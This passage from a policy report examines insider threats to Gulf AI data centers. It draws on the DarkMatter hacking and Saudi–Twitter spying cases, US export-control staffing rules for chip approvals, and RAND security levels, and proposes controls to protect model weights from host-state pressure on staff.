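The hacking expanded under DarkMatter. In May 2016 Baier paid an American company about $750,000 for a way to break into smartphones without any action by the owner. As delivered, it showed a notification on the phone and collected no data by itself. The team turned it into a system called Karma, which copied messages and passwords and hid where the attack came from. In October Baier bought a better version, with other tools and maintenance, for more than $1.3 million. It worked in 90 to 95% of attempts until the phones' manufacturer updated its software in August 2017.

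To an engineer on the project, each step may have looked like an improvement to a tool the team already had. By the end, the managers led staff responsible for thousands of operations.

Prosecutors charged the three with conspiring to break export controls and to commit computer and access device fraud, which includes the use of stolen passwords. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. Each penalty equaled the minimum that the agreement says the man gained from DarkMatter after federal income tax, so it roughly took back his pay. The men also had to cooperate with the FBI and leave any job with Emirati security agencies or their contractors. They agreed never to work for the agencies again and never to hold an American security clearance. If they complied for three years, the government would drop the charges.

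The State Department separately barred Adams and Baier from trade in military goods and services until July 2025, and Gericke until August 2025, according to the Federal Register. All three settled that case without admitting or denying the allegations.

An FBI official said the men "chose to ignore warnings", according to The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE*. That seems a fair criticism of the managers. But Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* reports that other former members of the program told Reuters they had believed the work was legal because their superiors promised them the US government had approved it. DarkMatter also hired people from around the world who had never worked for CyberPoint and may never have heard its lawyers' advice.

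DarkMatter's founder, Faisal al-Bannai, said in 2018 that the company did no hacking, though he acknowledged its close business ties to the Emirati government. In its answer to Alhathloul's lawsuit, DarkMatter Group (2025) denied her claims or said it didn't know whether they were true. Immergut has let the hacking claims proceed but has not decided whether DarkMatter hacked her phone.

### Lori Stroud's questions

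Stroud stayed on when the work moved to DarkMatter. She told Reuters that in the spring of 2017 she came across a page of an American's passport in the system. Her supervisors told her the team had collected it by mistake and would delete it. She then searched a list of requested targets, normally open only to Emirati staff but still accessible to her as lead analyst, and found more Americans. An Emirati colleague rebuked her for looking. A few days later she found three more American names, listed as journalists.

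She kept asking questions. She says her superiors then put her on leave, and that her phones and passport were taken before she was escorted out of the building. She could not fly home for two months.

Stroud gave a simpler account in 2021, saying she quit because she saw DarkMatter hacking US citizens, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*. She may well have resigned after her superiors put her on leave, but the difference matters because someone who simply quits can normally leave the country within days. Reuters reviewed emails and documents from the program, but Stroud appears to be the only source for the loss of her passport.

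The three managers testified that the team had a policy against hacking devices in the United States. Immergut gave their testimony little weight. Nobody produced a written copy of the policy, Baier remembered at least one accidental collection from a device in the United States, and the men had already admitted in 2021 that their systems reached computers in the country. Even if the policy existed, it depended on where a device was, not who owned it, so it wouldn't have protected an American journalist living in Beirut.

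Stroud's passport was taken after she had objected. This is the closest thing to coercion in the story, and nothing suggests that anyone used it to make her hack. The people who turned down DarkMatter's offer in early 2016 could apparently just go home. A year later, after Stroud had seen a list of names she wasn't supposed to see, leaving took two months. A worker who has doubts about a new employer is probably safer leaving at the handover than waiting to find out what it wants to hide.

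### The same technicians with a new employer

Data centers change contractors fairly often, usually for ordinary reasons such as price. Suppose an American firm has 30 technicians maintaining servers at an Abu Dhabi site, and the landlord gives the contract to an Emirati firm. The new firm doesn't know the building, so it hires 24 of the 30. The access records look normal because the same people are opening the same doors, and those people still know which camera is broken and who answers the phone at night.

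But their manager now reports to an Emirati company. Their old employer's rules no longer apply to them, and some American laws may not apply to the new employer. A week earlier, an employee approached by an official could have reported it to a security office in the United States, but now he would have to tell the Emirati firm or call his former employer.

A technician who doesn't like the change may have little time to decide and may feel pressure to accept it even if nobody threatens him, because turning down the new firm means finding another sponsor or leaving the country.

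Project Raven differs in important ways from a data center run for a foreign client. The Emirati government was CyberPoint's customer, so it was entitled to choose another contractor. It also chose the targets and received the results. DarkMatter hired people to hack, and those who had heard the Black briefing knew it. A data center's technicians sign up to keep machines running for the client, which controls the systems and can revoke anyone's access. Most technicians would presumably see an order to copy a model as a crime.

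Raven is therefore weak evidence that technicians would steal from a client because their employer had changed. It is much better evidence that an Emirati company can take over a foreign team's key people and knowledge within about three months, despite objections from the old employer's lawyers.

Some DarkMatter staff later moved to G42, according to SecurityWeek. DarkMatter also did ordinary security work, and there is no public evidence that former Raven hackers work in G42's data centers. An American operator could reasonably ask whether any do before accepting G42's choice of security staff.

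The United States has since made it harder for its former spies to take such jobs. A directive that implements laws passed after the Raven case bars people who held certain intelligence posts from some work for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*. This could affect a data center's security chief who used to work at the NSA, but not an electrician who never held an intelligence post.

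### Contract terms for a change of contractor

An American AI company is the customer at a data center, so it can protect itself in a way that CyberPoint couldn't. Its lease could require the landlord to get the company's written consent before replacing any contractor whose staff have unescorted access. Many commercial contracts already require consent to a change of control, meaning a sale of the company. Such a clause wouldn't have stopped DarkMatter, which could hire the people it wanted one by one without buying CyberPoint. The lease clause would also have to cover a new contractor that takes on the old one's staff, and any secondment to a government body.

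Each badge and account should be valid only for work with a named employer, so that all 24 transferred technicians lose access at midnight on the last day of the old contract. They can come back under escort while the AI company checks the new firm and screens them again. CyberPoint's experience suggests avoiding any period when both firms' staff share the same systems, or at least having someone from the AI company supervise them during it.

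This would be expensive, because escorting 24 people around the clock takes a lot of staff. The cooling system would need attention before the paperwork was finished, so the operator could let the cooling crew back in first, under escort, and postpone planned work in the server hall for a few weeks. It would also have to change door codes, shared passwords and anything else that the departing staff, including the six who didn't join the new firm, might remember.

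Each worker could sign a confidentiality agreement directly with the AI company, and it would stay in force if the worker changed employers. Workers could also get a phone number abroad to check whether the company has really approved an unusual request. Raven's staff had to rely on their superiors' word that the US government had agreed. Any promise of pay to workers who lose their permits could also cover those who decline to transfer, so that a technician with debts can realistically refuse.

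A contract won't stop a government that is determined to install its own firm. The government could order the landlord to change contractors on security grounds and forbid the landlord to tell the AI company why, or even that the order exists. The AI company might win damages in arbitration a year later, but by then the new staff would know the building as well as the old staff did. The company needs to be able to suspend accounts and withdraw encryption keys from outside the country on the day it learns of the change, without the landlord's help.

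## Saudi recruitment of Twitter employees

An aide to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman got help from two Twitter employees who stayed at the company, whereas DarkMatter had to hire its Americans away from their employer. In 2014 and 2015, while working at Twitter in San Francisco, where Saudi police had no power, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah looked up private data about Saudi critics. A jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent. Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial, so the account of what he did for the Saudis is still an allegation.

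Abouammo, an American citizen, handled Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. The aide, Bader Binasaker, ran the prince's charitable foundation, MiSK, and managed his personal finances. Ahmed Almutairi, whose Saudi marketing company worked for the royal family, acted as a go-between.

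Most of the details come from Wu's *Criminal Complaint* (2019), which is an FBI agent's sworn statement, and from the lower courts' rulings in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026).

| Step | Abouammo | Alzabarah |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Meets Binasaker on an office tour, June 2014 | Gets a call from Almutairi, February 2015 |
| Favor | Helps with requests about the prince's account | Almutairi asks him how Twitter verifies accounts, March 2015 |
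| Request | Binasaker raises a critic's account, December 2014 | No documented request, but he meets Binasaker in May 2015 |
| Access | Looks up the critic on seven days, December 2014 to February 2015 | Looks up more than 6,000 users, May to November 2015 |
| Payment | A watch, then $300,000 by January 2016 | No documented payment, but a job in Saudi Arabia |
| Discovery | FBI agents visit him, October 2018 | Twitter confronts him, December 2015 |

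### Ahmad Abouammo

The first requests were part of Abouammo's ordinary work. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, and his job was to help influential people there and deal with complaints about impostors. Binasaker asked him to get the prince's account verified, which meant adding a badge to confirm it was genuine.

In December 2014, at a Twitter event in London, Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch worth about $42,000. Twitter told its staff to report any gift worth more than $100. The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with over a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later, Abouammo opened the account's private details in an internal program called Profile Viewer, which could show a user's email address, phone number and internet address.

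Binasaker emailed Abouammo a dossier on @mujtahidd in January. In February, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo moved some of the money to the United States in amounts just under $10,000, labeled "family fund".

The payments continued after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. In July, Binasaker sent another $100,000 with an apology for the delay, and Abouammo replied, "Need anything from Twitter?" He asked former colleagues to verify Saudi officials' accounts and received a third $100,000 payment in January 2016.

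When FBI agents came to his home in Seattle in 2018, Abouammo told them the watch was worth about $500. While they waited, he went upstairs and created a fake invoice for $100,000 of consulting.

Prosecutors never found a message in which Abouammo passed on user data, and he denied doing so. The content of his WhatsApp messages with Binasaker was never recovered. The trial judge, Edward Chen, acknowledged the lack of direct evidence but found that the jury could infer a deal from the timing of the meetings, lookups and payments. He called the evidence for a wider conspiracy with Alzabarah and Almutairi "somewhat of a close call".

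The jury convicted Abouammo on six counts in August 2022 and acquitted him on five fraud counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Law & Crime reported that Judge Chen sentenced him to 42 months in prison, rather than the 87 months prosecutors wanted, and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

In December 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence. Chen had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025.

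On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for the fake invoice because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). He made the invoice in Seattle, but the trial was in California. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, according to the Miami Herald, so he is still convicted of acting as a Saudi agent. The case went back to the appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled again.

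### Ali Alzabarah

Abouammo told the FBI that he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials. He had known that Alzabarah was looking for work in Saudi Arabia. Alzabarah sent Almutairi his résumé in February 2015, three days after their first documented call.

On May 14, 2015, Alzabarah flew from San Francisco to the Washington area and back in one day to meet Binasaker, who was there with an official Saudi delegation. A week later he began looking up Twitter users, starting with @mujtahidd. He looked up about 5,500 users on a single day in June, possibly using bulk searches.

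The timing of some of Alzabarah's account access is hard to explain innocently. On May 29, he called Binasaker at 9:17 a.m. and opened a user's account at 9:18. Binasaker called him at 9:26, and he opened another account at 9:27. Later that day, the Saudi government sent Twitter emergency requests for data on both users, and Twitter granted them. The Saudis may have used Alzabarah to check which users were worth a formal request. A host state could likewise use an insider at a data center to find out what to demand from the company.

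The evidence that Alzabarah passed on data is stronger than the evidence that Abouammo did. On June 6 Alzabarah looked up four users, and about five hours later Binasaker saved a note about the same four. The note included the minute when one of them had last logged in, and Wu found that Twitter had not given the Saudi government that information.

Wu describes no payment to Alzabarah, but private notes in Alzabarah's Apple account show that he hoped for a reward and a permanent position that would secure his family's future. In June he wondered whether a government reward applied "to us", shortly after Saudi Arabia had offered $1.9 million for information that would prevent terrorist attacks. In July, during a month's leave in Saudi Arabia, he complained that others had taken the credit for his work.

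In the same July note, he wrote that "Father's matter is trivial," that one phone call would solve it, and that he had expected help with it in return for what he had done. He was annoyed at not getting a favor he thought he had earned. The note contains no threat, though an unresolved problem in Saudi Arabia could have given officials leverage over him. Wu doesn't explain what the father's matter was.

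In November, Alzabarah drafted a message thanking Binasaker and saying he was "very proud of my work with you". This message is weaker evidence that he was willing than the July note, because he wrote it for Binasaker to read and seems to have written the note for himself.

Twitter confronted him on December 2, 2015. He admitted looking at the accounts but said he had only been curious. Twitter put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out. That evening, FBI agents watched him as he and an associate tried to reach Binasaker and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. At about seven the next morning, he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter and emailed his resignation during the flight. Within a month he was working under Binasaker on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

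The Saudi government had no immediate comment when the charges became public in 2019, according to the Nepali news site Setopati. It doesn't appear to have given a fuller response since.

The data could have endangered the people it identified. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi Arabia had detained and tortured her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account. He appears to be Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, who the Middle East Democracy Center says is serving 20 years for anonymous satire. The public court papers don't establish that either Twitter employee exposed him.

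### What Twitter's controls missed

Both men could see more than their jobs required. According to Wu, Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, meaning he kept an old permission after the rules changed. The same could easily happen at an AI data center. A technician who helps move files between storage systems might still be able to open those systems a year later, and might first use that access when someone offers him money.

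Twitter had clear written rules on employees' access to users' accounts. Yoel Roth, who led its trust and safety department, testified that "technical access is not authorization". But the software let employees open those accounts without first giving a reason that someone else could check.

Alzabarah had no business reason to look up even one user, so his looking up 5,500 in a day should have been easy to notice. Abouammo's lookups were harder to judge. Wu writes that Abouammo's job didn't require private user data, but according to Chen's ruling, Twitter gave managers like him access to Profile Viewer so they could assess verification requests and complaints. A reviewer might reasonably have ignored one visit to a famous Saudi account, but seven days of visits should have raised questions.

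An administrator at an AI data center could likewise open a folder of model weights and claim to be investigating a fault. The operator could check that claim if administrators needed a repair request from someone else each time they opened the folder.

Twitter also logged who used Profile Viewer, and its investigators later used the log to reconstruct the lookups. But nearly six months passed between Alzabarah's busiest day and the confrontation, and Twitter reportedly acted only after someone warned it about him. He kept looking up users during his approved leave in Saudi Arabia, and he connected his Twitter laptop to the network of Almutairi's company. A rule suspending access during leave would have blocked those lookups. A data center could likewise suspend access for technicians who are off shift.

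An AI company would need to react much faster, because by the time someone reviews a six-month-old log, a thief could already be running the model. Weights are harder to take than user data, though. Alzabarah could have read out an email address over the phone, but terabytes of weights would have to be copied as files.

Twitter restricted access to user data after December 2015. But Peiter Zatko, its security chief from 2020 to 2022, alleged that insider threats were still "virtually unmonitored" and that about half of its 10,000 employees had access to sensitive live systems and user data. He made the complaint after Twitter fired him. If he was right, Twitter still had weak controls on insiders years after losing user data to a foreign government.

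### Paying an insider and threatening one

Abouammo told the FBI that Binasaker had repeatedly asked him to open the @mujtahidd account, and that "mounting pressure" from Saudi government contacts was one reason he left Twitter. But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened him, and he kept accepting money after he left.

In September 2015, Binasaker emailed him documents about Saudi penalties for hacking and for disclosing classified information. This could have been a warning, but it more likely concerned @mujtahidd, because the January dossier had accused that account of breaking Saudi law.

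As with Aldrich Ames, money was the obvious way to recruit Abouammo. Saudi officials had more power over Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who visited the kingdom while the lookups were going on. As far as the evidence shows, they still relied on his ambition. This suggests that a state may prefer to reward insiders even when it could threaten them.

A willing insider is more useful than a coerced one. In his July note, Alzabarah listed the equipment he needed and asked for regular meetings. Someone acting out of fear is more likely to do the minimum, make deliberate mistakes or look for a safe way to tell the employer. A safe way to report threats would not have helped Twitter, because apparently neither man wanted to be rescued.

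A government can also easily afford bribes. The watch and the three transfers were worth about $342,000 in total, less than 0.5% of the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost. Many technicians in the Gulf earn so little that a much smaller sum would tempt them.

Payments leave evidence, such as Abouammo's attempt to sell the watch online and the transfers that investigators could trace. But Twitter couldn't see a bank account in Beirut, so this evidence helped prosecutors three years later and did not stop the lookups. An employer will rarely see the bribe, so it has to notice unusual access.

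Abouammo could also quit when the requests became uncomfortable. He moved to Seattle and took another job, and Binasaker, though unhappy, kept paying him. A foreign technician who takes a bribe in Riyadh has much less freedom to stop, because the official who paid him may also be able to have him arrested for taking it.

A Saudi technician in Riyadh would also face less risk of punishment than Alzabarah did, because the technician would already be out of reach of American prosecutors. Alzabarah had to fly out of the United States to escape them.

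The Twitter case is stronger evidence than anything available about coercion at AI data centers, because a jury heard it and an appeals court upheld the finding that Abouammo was a Saudi agent. Threats are less likely than bribery to become public, so the case doesn't show that bribery is more common.

The Twitter case shows that a Gulf government can recruit employees of an American company that has no data center in the Gulf. Keeping the model weights in Texas would remove the host state's power over the local staff, but a Gulf government could still offer money to someone in Texas. Hiring only American citizens wouldn't prevent this either, since Abouammo was one.

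## American export rules on who may work at the site

The US government has some influence over who works at a Gulf data center because the chips inside are American. US export rules still apply to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States. A company may need approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to ship the chip to Abu Dhabi, and again to transfer it to a different user there. BIS can refuse a company chips, or approve them only if the company keeps certain people out of the server hall, though it can't change Emirati labor law.

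Exporters normally apply for a license for each sale. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) announced a shortcut for foreign data centers. An operator that passes a review by four government departments becomes a "validated end user" and can receive chips under one general authorization. In return, BIS may require on-site reviews, security commitments and assurances from the host government. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown research center CSET, notes that the program is voluntary.

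The detailed conditions followed in January 2025, in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. The government later said it would drop the broader rule that contained them, but it has since published nothing as specific about who may work in a foreign AI data center.

### What Supplement No. 10 requires

Paragraph 18 of the supplement, as BIS publishes it, requires the operator to have a plan for vetting everyone who gets access to the data center or its systems, including cleaners with badges and administrators who log in remotely. The operator must also run an insider-threat program based on a general manual from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

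The operator must also check whether anyone with unescorted access is on an American sanctions list. It should exclude anyone who has worked for a government, intelligence service or military in Macau or a "Group D:5" country, or for a party on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Someone who has worked for a private company headquartered in one of those places can get in, but only after extra vetting for ties or obligations that might lead them to act for such a company.

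Group D:5 consists of the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran, Syria, Sudan and Lebanon. It does not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and the UAE left Group D altogether in July 2026. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* still lists Saudi Arabia and Qatar in other parts of Group D, which cover chemical, biological and missile technology, but the United States sells weapons to both.

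This produces some strange results. Assume that none of the following people is under sanctions:

| Person seeking unescorted access | Result of the specific checks |
|---|---|
| Former officer of Emirati or Saudi state security | Passes |
| Technician under an Emirati exit ban | Passes |
| Administrator whose brother is in a Saudi prison | Passes |
| American engineer who once worked for a private software company in Shanghai | Needs additional vetting |
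| Lebanese electrician who once worked for a ministry in Beirut | Excluded |

The checks are a sensible way to keep China and a few other adversaries away from the chips, but they do almost nothing to stop a host state from placing its own person on the staff or threatening someone already there.

The insider-threat program might still detect host-state pressure on staff. Paragraph 18 tells operators to pay particular attention to insiders who could enable access by "individuals or any other entities", which is broad enough to include the host government. An operator that took this seriously could ask staff about exit bans and give them a safe way to report threats. But the paragraph doesn't mention such pressure, so an operator that never considered it could probably still satisfy BIS.

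Paragraph 13 has the same gap on ownership. BIS borrowed its test for foreign ownership, control or influence from the rules for American defense contractors, which also cover owners from friendly countries, but in the supplement it narrowed the test to influence connected with Macau or Group D:5. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, which alone wouldn't count against the company, though an old Chinese investment might.

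Paragraph 2 may be stricter. It requires the operator, its parent companies and their staff, in their professional roles, to have no ties to "military end users", and it names no country. Read literally, it might disqualify a company that does joint research with the Emirati army. But BIS is unlikely to treat ties to the UAE's Ministry of Defense as disqualifying, because it took the definition from a rule about China, Russia and a few other countries and has since cleared the ministry to receive advanced chips.

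Paragraph 14 of the supplement requires an accredited outside assessor to certify every year that the data center meets a demanding American government security standard, which includes controls on the staff of outside contractors. It also requires procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. At a Gulf site, the host state is the party most able to seize them. BIS evidently considered that someone might take the hardware by force, even if it didn't consider threats to the technicians.

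Paragraph 8 limits where an approved operator may store the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10^26 operations whose weights are not public. Sites in the United States and 18 close partners qualify automatically, but no Gulf state is among them. A site anywhere else except Macau and Group D:5 countries qualifies if a company from one of those 19 places owns or operates it and it meets the supplement's security and staffing requirements. Stargate UAE could therefore hold such weights because OpenAI and Oracle operate it, but a site that G42 both owned and operated could not.

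However, this condition concerns the company's headquarters, so an American operator can still rely on an Emirati landlord's electricians and a local firm's guards. A separate limit on how fast data may leave the machines applies regardless of who works there.

### Whether the supplement still applies

The Biden administration added the supplement to the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, its system for controlling exports of advanced chips and model weights worldwide. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. It planned to write a replacement. But the supplement's text was still in the federal code on August 26, 2026, according to *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations.

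BIS states in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it isn't enforcing the compliance requirements that the Diffusion Rule introduced. It still enforces a November 2023 requirement for a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country, even if the company operates elsewhere. The law firm Pillsbury writes that non-enforcement leaves companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

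Even if fully in force, the supplement would apply only to operators that wanted validated status. BIS said it would list validated operators by name in the regulations, and there appears to be no public report of a Gulf data center gaining that status. Paragraph 18 therefore probably doesn't bind anyone in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh today. An AI company could still copy the paragraph into a contract, preferably adding the host state to the checks.

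The government has not found a general replacement. In March 2026 it circulated draft regulations that would have required foreign buyers to get American licenses. An industry source called them "diffusion 2.0", according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week later. That same month the department invited American consortia to propose exports of complete AI systems, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Washington has mostly made decisions about the Gulf one company or country at a time.

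### The chip approvals and their security terms

The clearest staffing condition on a Gulf chip approval comes from leaked terms of Microsoft's export license for the UAE. In December 2024, two people familiar with the license told Axios that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from Group D:5 countries and anyone on the Entity List (*Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, 2024). GZERO Media also reported extensive prohibitions on who could enter the facility, with Chinese officials and people under sanctions among those barred.

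If "from" refers to nationality, this is harsher than paragraph 18 for some workers. A Sudanese cleaner who grew up in Abu Dhabi and never worked in Sudan would fail, while an Emirati who used to work in intelligence would still pass.

Later approvals were larger, but their published terms were vaguer. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, according to Middle East Eye. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) quotes a Microsoft executive who mentioned efforts on "cybersecurity and physical security". Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have published rules on who may work at its Emirati sites.

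G42 and Humain got their own approvals on November 19, 2025. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, so each approval covered about 7% of the chips for such a site. He supports the sales but wants the government to publish the requirements, including those on physical security.

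G42 has disclosed somewhat more. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company says its chips come under the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls it developed with American approval. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 screens workers, customers and visitors and doesn't let Chinese nationals work at its data centers. The computing equipment is also physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems. That separation would limit what a coerced cooling mechanic could reach, whichever government was behind the threat, but the ban on Chinese workers wouldn't help if the threat came from an Emirati official.

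The biggest change came on July 10, 2026, in the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) receive advanced chips without a license. Other companies in the UAE still need a license but can ask to join the list.

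The new rule sets no conditions on who may work at the sites, and one provision makes it easier to employ Emiratis. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, so an engineer's citizenship can determine which technical documents she may read. The provision lets the Emirati government and some approved companies share more of this technology with Emirati staff without a license.

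Khazna, which owns the buildings, is not named on the list. It may not need to be, because the rule covers the companies that receive and use the chips, and a landlord might do neither. Khazna's technicians and guards could therefore work around hundreds of thousands of advanced chips without BIS having considered who they are.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. By then they must be headquartered in the United States or apply again, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it would satisfy the ownership condition in paragraph 8 without replacing anyone who works in the building.

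Saudi Arabia got no such exemption, so Humain still needs export licenses. The US government can therefore attach staffing conditions to Humain's next shipment, which it can no longer do with OpenAI's shipments to Abu Dhabi.

The governments involved do not appear to have published any staffing terms for the Saudi or Emirati deals, though confidential terms may well exist, as the leak about Microsoft's license suggests. CSET describes the deals as pairing Gulf money with American technology to build large-scale infrastructure. When American and Emirati officials met in March 2026, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

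### Are American operation and audits enough?

Critics and supporters of the Gulf sites argue mostly about whether China will get the chips. Neither side has said much in public about what happens if an Emirati or Saudi official threatens a technician, but their positions affect staffing.

Critics think Washington has given up too much control. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, write that G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. They expect that model weights may become harder to protect from theft, because the American government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. They also found no new security commitments from the UAE in return. If they are right, the government has lost its easiest way to require better vetting, which was to write such conditions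 into licenses.

*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about possible national security risks from the rule. It also reports that MGX, the Emirati state-backed investor that owns part of Khazna, used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. BIS says in the rule it intends to look favorably on MGX's chip applications.

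Officials in both countries say that security is good and improving. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised a voluntary G42 plan to track chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. He told a House committee that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the UAE's new export status will itself strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS points to its export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities against smuggling.

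Helberg's plan would be useful against a customer who rents computing power under a false name, but it is much weaker against a coerced administrator, who has a genuine account and reason to log in. An inspector who counts the chips won't detect that a model has been copied, because copying it doesn't require removing any hardware. An export control officer who depends on cooperation from the Emirati authorities is badly placed to investigate those authorities.

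Having an American company operate the data center gives more protection. It is a good defense against pressure on the company, though only a partial one against pressure on individual employees. An Oracle employee can report a threat to her company's security office in the United States, while a Khazna employee's superiors answer to G42's chairman. But an American employer can't cancel an exit ban, and the landlord's staff may still outnumber its own in the building.

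Audits could help if they also covered the period after a technician gets a badge. At present, an assessor can confirm that an operator checked the technician's employment history beforehand, but someone may threaten him two years later. The assessor could also check whether, in the past year, the operator had met privately and outside the Gulf with everyone who has sensitive access.

Washington could use G42's April deadline to demand such terms. It could ask G42 to report within hours if anyone with unescorted access is detained, and ask the UAE to promise in writing that officials will send requests to the company's lawyers and never to individual staff. The Emirati government could break that promise, but a technician could show it to an official who claimed to be acting on orders, and a violation would give the State Department specific grounds for a complaint.

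### Conflicts with hiring quotas

The existing American rules don't conflict with Emiratization or Saudization. Emiratis and Saudis aren't from Group D:5 countries, and an ordinary career in their own government doesn't disqualify them under paragraph 18. The rules may even lead operators to hire more Emiratis or Saudis, because an operator that excludes Chinese, Lebanese, Sudanese and Syrian applicants has fewer foreigners to choose from.

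Washington could close the gap by adding the host state to the list, but in the UAE this could conflict with local hiring. Paragraph 18 excludes people who have worked for a listed country's military, and the UAE has required military service of young male citizens since 2014. If conscription counts as employment, the change would exclude a large share of working-age Emirati men, including many with no connection to intelligence.

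An operator with 200 skilled staff and a quota of 20 Emiratis could probably still meet the quota by giving the excluded men jobs that don't require unescorted access. But the Emirati government might object to an American rule that treated its citizens' national service as a security problem.

In Saudi Arabia the conflict would be much harder to avoid because the law reserves particular posts for Saudis. Suppose five of the 12 Saudi security analysts at a site with a government customer used to work for government agencies. If an American license excluded those five, the remaining seven could keep only one person on duty around the clock. The operator couldn't legally fill the gaps with foreigners, and many of the qualified Saudi replacements would also have worked for the state.

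Both governments might also want the same personnel files. Paragraph 11 of the supplement requires operators to keep compliance records, which could include vetting records, for five years and give them to BIS on request. Saudi regulators can ask for much the same information about security staff, and they might object to a foreign government having it. An operator could reduce the problem by giving BIS an auditor's certificate that the vetting took place, and handing over individual files only when BIS has a specific concern.

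The US government could avoid the conflict over who may hold these jobs by requiring two people in different countries to approve access to the model weights. A Saudi analyst could then keep her job under Saudi law but could not release a model on her own, and the two governments would not have to agree on whether she was trustworthy.

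## Technical limits on what site staff can reach

A Saudi analyst who can't release a model without a colleague in Seattle has little to give an official who threatens her. An operator can extend that arrangement to the whole site, so that staff in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can keep the machines running but can't copy what is on them. This works fairly well for access through software but much less well for physical access, because somebody has to work next to the servers, and chipmakers' guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

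### Where insiders enter RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker from stealing model weights. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, and RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Guards, visitor records, encrypted storage |
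| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people, few people with access, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most state operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones near the machines |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Nobody works alone, weekly equipment inspections |

SL3 is too low for a Gulf site, and SL4 is a more sensible minimum, because a host state that pressures a technician can combine an insider's access with its own resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that extends the SL scheme, reproduces the definitions of these levels. The SL3 insider has good access but less money and skill than a criminal group with ten professionals and $1 million, while an SL4 attacker has about 100 specialists and $10 million. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not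 yet possible.

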